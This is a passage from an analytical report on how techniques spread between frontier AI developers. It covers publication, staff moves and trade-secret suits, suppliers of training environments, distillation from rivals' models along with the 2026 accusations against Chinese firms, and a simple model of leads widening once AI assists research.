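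By one estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. At that rate, a leader with ten times the computation of a follower makes about 30% fewer errors. If the follower scores 90% on a test, the leader scores 93%, a difference few users would notice. But if a long task fails whenever one step goes wrong, the leader can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long at the same reliability. The gap can therefore close for routine questions but persist for month-long projects.

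One premise of the argument is that better methods reach every developer, which is much of what the modularity claim is meant to establish. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow the followers considerably, but maintain that developers will still converge eventually unless shared progress stops altogether.

Some evidence suggests that capabilities do spread to people with little computing power. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. But companies with large budgets, including Google and OpenAI, train some of these models, so they are evidence that frontier capabilities soon become cheap to use, not that a developer with a fixed budget can produce them.

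### Similar budgets or separable parts

The lags fit differences in computation fairly well. The richest American developers have recently been three to twelve weeks apart on the index, while Chinese developers, some with a tenth of the computation, have averaged seven months behind. If separable parts made copying quick regardless of resources, budgets would matter less. The Chinese developers' lag might be even longer without the leaders' outputs, which some of them train on.

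Similar budgets can't be the whole explanation, because xAI had the computing power and still fell behind. Tight coupling would explain that, since chips are of little use without a combination of methods that works on them. Poor management would also explain it, and Second Thoughts mentions that key staff left.

Followers must also have had good methods, because DeepSeek matched GPT-5 with much less computation. But dates and scores don't show how they got those methods. Short leads are therefore weaker evidence that the stack is modular than that several developers have comparable budgets and broadly similar knowledge. Finding out how the knowledge spread requires tracing particular techniques from one firm to another.

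## How techniques pass between firms through papers, staff and suppliers

A technique can leave the firm that developed it in a published paper, with an employee who changes jobs, or through a supplier that works for several developers. A paper or an open-weight model gives rivals whatever its makers chose to write down or release. Experienced staff also know which methods work together and which failed. A supplier delivers a finished part, such as a set of training problems, that the buyer can use without knowing how to make it.

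### What developers publish

Other developers have adopted two methods that DeepSeek published. Moonshot AI uses its compressed attention design. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, is now in common use, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Rivals could use these methods without hiring DeepSeek's staff or getting its permission, but they had to solve the problems that came up in their own stacks, as Moonshot did when it combined the attention design with the Muon optimizer.

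Firms also change their minds about what to publish. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in an essay, partly on the grounds that outside developers would help improve Meta's own. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta had reportedly discussed dropping its largest open-weight Llama 4 model for a closed one. It was expected to keep the parameters of its next generation private at first and release open versions "eventually". Alibaba has released most of its models openly since mid-2024 but has kept the best closed. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

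A follower that depends on other firms' publications can therefore lose its source at short notice. Alibaba's policy also suggests that firms are most likely to hold back the models their rivals most want to study.

### Knowing that something is possible

A firm can help its rivals just by announcing a result, even if it keeps the method secret. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run one, in 1954, and other runners soon followed. When one AI developer makes a breakthrough, the others learn that the goal is within reach and put more effort into it.

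Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a new training method can work at all. If it can, each serious attempt has a 50% chance of success. After one failed attempt, the probability that the method can work falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

After three failures, the next attempt has about a 3% chance of success, and the laboratory would be sensible to give up. If a rival then demonstrates the method, the laboratory learns that its attempts were at fault, and the next one again has a 50% chance. Knowing that a method works is most useful when the method is tightly coupled to the rest of the stack, because a sound idea can then fail over one wrong setting.

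AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented example. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. A small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design, including that it used attention and predicted a structure directly from the sequences of related proteins, but not its detailed architecture, loss functions or training methods.

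Reasoning models followed a similar course. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training recipe, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The table's figures for computation and protein results come from Epoch AI.

| | RoseTTAFold, after AlphaFold 2 | DeepSeek-R1, after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Within seven months | About four months |
| Original's training computation (operations) | 3 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
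| Follower's training computation (operations) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Follower's result | 80.3% average accuracy, compared with 90.2% | Close behind OpenAI on some tests |

RoseTTAFold was only a partial match, since its shortfall from a perfect score was twice as large as AlphaFold 2's. It may not have been cheaper to train either. Epoch AI worked out its computation from the hardware, 64 Nvidia V100 chips running for four weeks at an assumed 30% of their peak speed. The result implies a peak for each chip of about

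1.4 × 10²¹ / (64 × 2.4 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.3) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

That is the V100's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but the chip also has matrix units that are about four times as fast. If the academics ran those units at 30% of their peak, they needed nearly 6 × 10²¹ operations, about twice as many as AlphaFold 2.

The tenfold difference in training compute between o1 and R1 comes mainly from their base models. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little, so its figure for o1 is effectively an estimate for GPT-4o. It estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That leaves about 0.7 × 10²⁴ of R1's total for everything DeepSeek added afterwards, or roughly a fifth of the compute used for the base. These figures leave out failed experiments, so they can't show how much compute DeepSeek saved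 by knowing that o1 worked.

Both firms added reasoning to a base model they already had, which is good evidence that this stage is separable. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove the improvement in OpenAI's models for 18 months. The base still has to be suitable, as the experiments with Llama and Qwen showed.

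The four-month delay is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make DeepSeek's real delay longer. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement, and Anthropic didn't release one until February 2025. If the rumour is true, working out the method took Anthropic much less time than turning it into a product.

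An announcement gives rivals a goal but none of the components, so it can prompt quick imitation even in a tightly coupled field. The RoseTTAFold team had to design most of its system itself. Its speed is therefore evidence that capable researchers can often find their own route to a known result, but only weak evidence that they could have copied AlphaFold 2 piece by piece.

### What employees take with them

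Tight coupling makes experienced recruits more valuable. In the earlier example of a product with eight parts, a recruit from the leading firm might raise a copier's chance of getting each part right from 70% to 90%. If the parts are independent, the copier's expected benefit rises from 70% to 90% of the full amount. If all eight have to be right, it rises from 6% to 43%, about seven times as much. A recruit may also know which published ideas the old employer tried and dropped, and papers rarely report that.

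Most public evidence about hiring comes from anecdotes and lawsuits. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French developer Mistral AI, while many more have gone from universities to the richest firms. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

California, where many AI developers are based, makes it hard for employers to stop staff from joining a rival. The state voids agreements not to compete, and since January 2024 employers have had to tell staff that such agreements are void. Its courts also reject the argument that a person in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Trade-secret law is therefore one of the few remedies employers have left. American firms filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about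 20% more than the year before, according to figures in Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*.

In the best-known AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. xAI said eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer, and two of them had taken source code or other confidential material. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it hires "fairly and lawfully" and called the suit groundless. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to the eight departures but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI".

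xAI's second attempt centred on a presentation that one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted the secrets of Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model. On 15 June 2026 the judge dismissed the case for good. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, she called it routine to ask candidates about their past work. She also held that passively receiving a secret does not amount to misappropriating it. Li denies wrongdoing and never worked for OpenAI, which withdrew its offer after xAI obtained a temporary court order against him.

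xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The latest ruling went partly xAI's way. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that on 30 September the judge refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, because its claims had fallen short without being "objectively specious".

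The court did not decide whether xAI's methods would have improved OpenAI's models, which is the question that matters most for leads. OpenAI probably didn't need them, because GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within about a month, and that is very little time to rebuild a model around another firm's techniques.

Even a plaintiff with a better case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its method. Beck Reed Riden contrasts AI models with ordinary products, where a copied bug or design feature may be visible. Nobody can tell by inspecting a language model which training technique produced a given ability. Courts can sometimes infer copying from speed. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, an expert testified that a start-up could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after its founder's colleague left the plaintiff. This inference is weaker for language models, because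 honest developers also improve quickly once they know what is possible.

Taking hardware to another firm leaves more evidence than taking knowledge of training methods, because an engineer can remember that two methods clash without carrying anything out. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over consumer devices, alleging that an OpenAI executive had asked Apple staff to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. Apple says in its filing that more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

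### Parts from shared suppliers

Reinforcement learning has created a market for training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. Each task comes with a grader, usually a program, that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain describe how this market works in an article for Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at suppliers and developers.

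| Item | Reported price or cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Environments are a good example of a module. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell them, most with fewer than 20 employees. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many so that competition will lower prices. They also believe Anthropic requires most of its suppliers to build on specified software frameworks. Such a requirement works as an interface, because a small firm can build a useful environment without knowing anything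 about the model that will train on it.

The same task may still be worth less to a weaker developer, because reinforcement learning needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a leader's model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

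1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%.

If a follower's model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it has only about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. The follower could train on worked solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. One supplier said trailing developers do tend to do this, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

Developers can also pay for exclusive use of a part, which keeps it from their rivals. A supplier that expects to sell an environment to *n* developers at a price *p* would want about *np* to sell it to only one. The reported premium of four to five times therefore fits a market with four or five likely buyers for each product, close to Second Thoughts' count of five companies that can afford a frontier model. Exclusivity protects the buyer only until another supplier builds something similar. Rivals may not even need a supplier for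 coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub into 21,336 usable tasks, and DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

Suppliers can also spread parts of AI development across borders. Kourabi and Patel believe the data company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American ones, and that access to Surge greatly helped Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They offer no documents to support this, but it would help explain how those models improved so quickly at office work.

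Orders for data can also reveal a developer's plans. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and worked for most of the large developers. After Meta took over much of the company in 2025, several of them largely stopped using it so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most. In September 2025 Scale AI sued a competitor, Mercor, alleging that a former executive had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies about a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor then had a security breach, which The Next Web (2026) reports may have exposed several developers' training strategies and criteria for choosing data. Developers now do more of this work themselves, and Barber and Denain give secrecy as one reason.

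Environments cost little compared with computation. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, whereas OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. A follower that bought every environment on the market would still lack the chips to make full use of them. Chips also come from shared suppliers, but export controls restrict which ones Chinese developers can buy, so some rent computing power abroad or rely on smuggled chips.

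### Whether copying favours followers

Epoch AI argues that a developer with ten times the computation can keep its tenfold advantage, because leaders copy from followers too. Followers also still have to do their own research, even when they can copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, still use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs.

Economic research on other industries suggests that firms benefit from each other's research, but only to a limited extent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises 2–3% when firms with similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. If that held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in other firms' research spending would make a firm 1.6 to 2 times as valuable. Market value is a poor proxy for model quality, but the estimate somewhat supports Epoch AI's doubt that copying could make up for a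 tenfold gap in computation.

However, the leader has less to copy than a follower does. Suppose there are 100 useful techniques, of which the leader knows 80 and the follower 50, including 40 that both know. If they shared everything, the leader would learn 10 techniques and the follower 40. Both would then know 90, and the leader would have no advantage in know-how.

It would not remove an advantage in computation. Suppose each technique raises efficiency by 2% and the leader also has ten times the computation. Before the exchange, the leader is ahead in effective computation by a factor of

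10 × 1.02³⁰ ≈ 18.

After the exchange, the leader is ahead by a factor of 10 in effective computation. If effective computation grows 30-fold a year, the follower's lag falls from about ten months to eight. Copying favours the follower here, but most of the lag remains. If the leader's advantage in computation were only twofold, the same exchange would cut the lag from about four and a half months to less than three.

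The example also assumes that a technique is equally useful to every developer. If the parts of a developer's stack are tightly coupled, the follower might gain less from its 40 new techniques because it has fewer chips to test which ones suit its stack.

### What money bought for xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta show how far a rich firm can get by hiring people and buying equipment. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from established laboratories, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It built very large data centres and, from the start, hired its own tutors to produce training data. It reached Grok 4 in a little over two years. Grok 4's shortfall of about three points against GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index is roughly three months of progress at the pace OpenAI kept up over the following year.

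That result was expensive. If better methods and data make training ten times as efficient each year, needing nearly eight times the computation of GPT-5 is equivalent to being about

12 × log 8 / log 10 ≈ 11 months

behind in know-how. Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' computation are too rough to take the figure literally, but they suggest that xAI made up for weaker methods with more chips. Buying the same chips as other developers didn't give it their efficiency.

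Meta already had a large computing budget and years of experience with its Llama models when it recruited heavily from other laboratories in the summer of 2025, after releasing Llama 4 that April. Some of Scale AI's staff joined Meta's new superintelligence group, mostly as leaders. The rebuilt organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the main wave of hiring.

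OpenAI stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index throughout that spring, and Muse Spark did not move Meta into first place. Recruits may know what worked at their old firms, but they have to make it work with a new employer's data, software and colleagues. Buying a supplier also had a drawback, because Scale AI lost much of its work for other developers and the view it gave of what those developers were doing.

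The experience of these two firms suggests that spending can bring a firm fairly close to the frontier within one to three years, but that the last part of the gap is harder to close with money. It is weaker evidence about modularity, because each firm could afford to build or rebuild a whole stack.

Firms that can't afford a whole stack are better evidence of what separable parts are worth. According to Kourabi and Patel, the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf used data from their own users to post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. They could not have outspent the leaders, so they must have gained from being able to work on post-training alone. But they specialise in programming, and they can start at post-training only if another firm has paid for a suitable base model and lets them use it.

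## Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can gain from a leader's whole stack without access to any of its parts. It sends questions to the leader's model, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Good answers pass on some of the benefit of the leader's data, optimiser and reinforcement learning, even if the follower doesn't know how these fit together. In the earlier example of a product with eight interlocking parts, a copier had to get all eight right to gain anything, but a follower that trains on answers doesn't have to copy the parts.

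A tightly coupled stack therefore gives the leader little protection against this kind of copying. The follower still needs a base model that can learn from the leader's outputs, and a working stack to train it on.

### What an answer reveals

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks a token. A developer that distils its own models, as DeepSeek does with its specialists, can train the student model on all those probabilities. A rival usually sees only the tokens the model picked.

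Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the student's. In the usual form, training on full probabilities minimises

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

summed over the vocabulary. Training on text minimises

−log *q*(*x*),

where *x* is the one token that the teacher happened to pick. Averaged over many picks, the two quantities are equal, so text steers the student towards the same target with more noise. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 90%. A rival would have to ask about 100 times to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, whereas the model's owner can read it off after a single calculation.

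Text has practical advantages, though. The student can have a different tokeniser and architecture from the teacher's, and the rival can discard wrong answers wherever it can check them. Epoch AI considers "distillation" inaccurate for training on outputs alone, but most of the industry uses it that way.

Even a small number of a rival model's answers can be useful. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

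### Patel's explanation for short lags

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who writes for SemiAnalysis) thinks distillation explains why followers stay close. He makes the argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026:

1. Models have improved mainly through more and better data, including data that developers use computation to produce.
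2. Followers can draw such data from a leader's public interface.
3. They can't extract its hyperparameters, training tricks or small architectural refinements that way.
4. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Catching up would be harder if tricks were driving most of the progress, so the main driver is probably data.

Patel treats reinforcement learning as a way to make data, since it turns repeated attempts at a problem into correct solutions the model can learn from. If the leader's model succeeds once in 50 attempts, the leader pays for about 50 attempts per correct solution. After training, the model may solve the problem nearly every time, so a follower can get a solution by asking once. Patel also stresses the cost of human experts, who write examples and marking guides. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of them.

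The evidence for data as the main driver depends on how broadly one defines data. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, ran the crossed experiment on recipes and datasets for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Better data brought larger gains than better recipes, but only in pretraining and on small models. Kourabi and Patel credit 18 months of gains at OpenAI to post-training. These gains are an improvement in data by Patel's definition, but one could just as well attribute them to more computation for reinforcement learning.

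Patel is probably right that nobody can infer a learning rate from a model's answers, but a follower can copy what a trick achieved without learning the trick. Suppose a leader invents a better optimiser, and its model writes better proofs as a result. A follower that trains on those proofs gets part of the benefit, even if it never hears of the optimiser. The speed at which followers catch up is therefore not evidence that data matters more than tricks, because distillation would help them in either case. Followers also learn tricks through papers and staff, and the lags between developers roughly fit the differences in their computation.

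A follower that copies only the results can't use the optimiser to train its next model, so it must return to the leader for more answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came during MiniMax's distillation campaign. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other firms' breakthroughs.

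### How much expert data contributed

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed Patel's view of expert data in the *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would not have made a huge difference to progress. In his view, developers now have better training environments mainly because they know which ones to build and because they use AI models to build them. He also attributes most of the improvement in pretraining data to better filtering, which developers can study using chips, without needing domain experts.

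Greenblatt guessed that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. The reported figures of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computation and $1 billion for Anthropic's environments fit that range, though they come from different firms. Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. He had earlier cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as a sign of what good expert data is worth. Greenblatt answered that, judged by spending, computation looks far more important.

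Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because taking away two doublings leaves a quarter of the data, while Patel's oil comparison involves taking away all of it. Expert data could be indispensable and still bring little extra benefit beyond a certain amount. Neither man had a direct measurement. Greenblatt suggested testing this by comparing current post-training methods using very few experts with 2024 methods using a great many, and he expected the current methods to do quite well.

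If Greenblatt is right, the most valuable part of a leader's data work is knowing which environments to build and how, and followers can't copy that just by collecting answers. But they can also use the leader's model to help with the engineering. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop training infrastructure and to advance its research on architectures and reinforcement-learning environments.

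### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek itself trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, including Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The results are the clearest public evidence of how much a student model can learn this way. The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives each student's margin over guessing on GPQA as a share of R1's.

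| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of R1's GPQA margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

The smallest student scored fairly close to R1 on MATH but did little better than guessing on science questions, so MATH alone would exaggerate how much it had learned. Small models can store fewer facts, and problem-solving methods seem easier to pass on than broad knowledge. The MATH scores may also overstate the benefit of distillation, since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen mathematics models improved under almost any training, even with random rewards.

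R1's outputs amounted to about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations,

or roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek appears to have spent on turning its base model into R1. Several passes would still cost less than 1%. But the student started from a base model that Alibaba had already paid to pretrain, and distillation didn't remove that cost.

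Epoch AI tried to convert such results into savings in pretraining computation. The saving was a hundredfold or more on MATH and several-fold on GPQA. For a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses a several-fold saving, based on weaker evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its pipeline, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

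Even a threefold saving would matter. With a tenfold gap in computation and 30-fold yearly growth in effective computation, a follower is about eight months behind. If distillation reduces the gap to 10/3, the lag falls to

12 × log(10/3) / log 30 ≈ 4 months.

However, a follower that relies on distillation alone can't overtake the leader, and delays in copying set a lower limit on the gap between them. If the leader finishes a model two months before releasing it, and the follower needs three months to collect answers and train on them, the follower can't match that model until at least five months after the leader finished it.

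### Skills that examples don't teach

Test scores can exaggerate how closely a student matches its teacher. Developers can choose training questions that resemble a well-known test, and the student then does better on that test than on users' actual tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

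Long tasks bring another difficulty, because the teacher's examples seldom show how to recover from the student's own mistakes. A student that goes wrong on 2% of steps and never recovers would complete a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. If it learned to recover from half of its mistakes, the figure would rise to about 61%. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model can practise recovering. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, argues that followers will probably still have to build the training environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

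A leader's model can also help a follower with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says competitors have used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. The follower still has to supply the chips and keep the training stable.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's outputs. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Infobae lists seven Chinese developers that Anthropic named in a longer report on 10 September.

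| Developer | Date of Anthropic's report | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | Over 3.4 million (June and July) |

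These counts are a poor measure of how much the developers learned. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models on R1's outputs. Some of the later traffic may not have been for training, because Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed on its replies.

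Anthropic says it traced the February accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, supports export controls on chips, and uses the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed. The traffic may well have been real without accounting for most of that progress.

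Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. It told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That explanation doesn't rule out some use of Claude's answers. K3 could have benefited from both, since a better architecture makes training and serving more efficient, while training on answers improves particular skills.

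China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any actual evidence. In its statement, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry mainly argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on copying, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. The first argument would count against the claim that a model was trained from the start on a brand-new rival's outputs, but a developer can collect answers from older models for months and switch to a new one late in training, as MiniMax allegedly did.

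The US government backed the accusers. In July a White House official said Moonshot had built K3 by using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan reports in *White House* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same month. On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese firms that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

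A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. No published experiment settles how much distillation contributed, but events after American firms strengthened their safeguards provide a rough test.

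In another Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, unnamed people said the safeguards had slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot by November. They said this was partly why Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. New American limits on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and could cause further delay, which will make the safeguards' later effects harder to separate from those of the limits. If the accounts are right, answers from American models had helped both developers considerably.

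Computation probably matters more than distillation for Chinese developers' largest models. Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects obstacles to distillation to slow the post-training of interim releases, and limits on computation to hold back the pretraining of flagship models.

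### Keeping the strongest models out of reach

A developer can train on a rival model's outputs only if it can get them. Anthropic let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. When only selected customers can use a capability, the developer can vet them and watch for unusual use. Rivals have to learn from generally available models, so the older the best public model is, the further behind they are.

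Safeguards can have a similar effect on a public model. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, found its defences too hard to get past and turned to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. If Zhipu needed another three months to use the answers, it would be aiming for a level that Anthropic's public models had reached seven months earlier.

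Withholding a model costs the leader revenue, and it hinders rivals only while they have no good substitute. A source told Reuters that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as Claude's and OpenAI's outputs became harder to obtain. One firm's restrictions therefore protect only the abilities in which its model is clearly ahead of every other available model. Leaders may also give some of those abilities away indirectly. Anthropic notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A rival that trains on a smaller version's answers can pick up part of what that version learned from the larger model.

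## What changes if AI systems do the research

Followers learn from the models that leaders release, but a leader can use its newest model for its own research before any outsider has access. If that speeds up the research, the next model arrives sooner, and a small lead might grow even if rivals copy as quickly as before. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged such gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the gap in computation stayed the same. Past lags come mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they may be a poor guide to future ones.

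### A lead that feeds itself

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let *g* be the gap in capability between a leader and its followers, *s* the extra research speed that each unit of gap gives the leader, and *d* the rate at which followers absorb the gap. The gap then changes at the rate

d*g*/d*t* = (*s* − *d*)*g*.

With *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 1.0 a year, the gap halves in about a year. With *s* = 1.5 and the same *d*, it doubles in about 1.4 years.

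Modularity may raise both *s* and *d*. It can let more AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) work in parallel on separate parts, but it can also make those parts easier for rivals to copy. Suppose a more modular stack doubles *s* and raises *d* by half.

| Help from AI | Stack | *s* | *d* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less modular | 0.3 | 1.0 | Halves in 12 months |
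| Weak | More modular | 0.6 | 1.5 | Halves in 9 months |
| Strong | Less modular | 1.5 | 1.0 | Doubles in 17 months |
| Strong | More modular | 3.0 | 1.5 | Doubles in 5.5 months |

The same change to the stack helps followers when AI adds little to research, and helps the leader when AI adds a lot.

A lead can also widen before *s* overtakes *d*. Suppose the leader's extra chips add 8 points to the gap every year, whatever the AI contributes. With *d* = 1, the gap settles at

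8 / (1 − *s*) points,

which is 8 points when *s* is zero, about 11 when *s* is 0.3 and 20 when *s* is 0.6.

In the model, followers do research with their own, weaker AI. In practice, they can often pay to use a leader's public AI model. The gap that matters for *s* is therefore between the leader's internal model and the best model followers can get for research.

### What developers report about their own research

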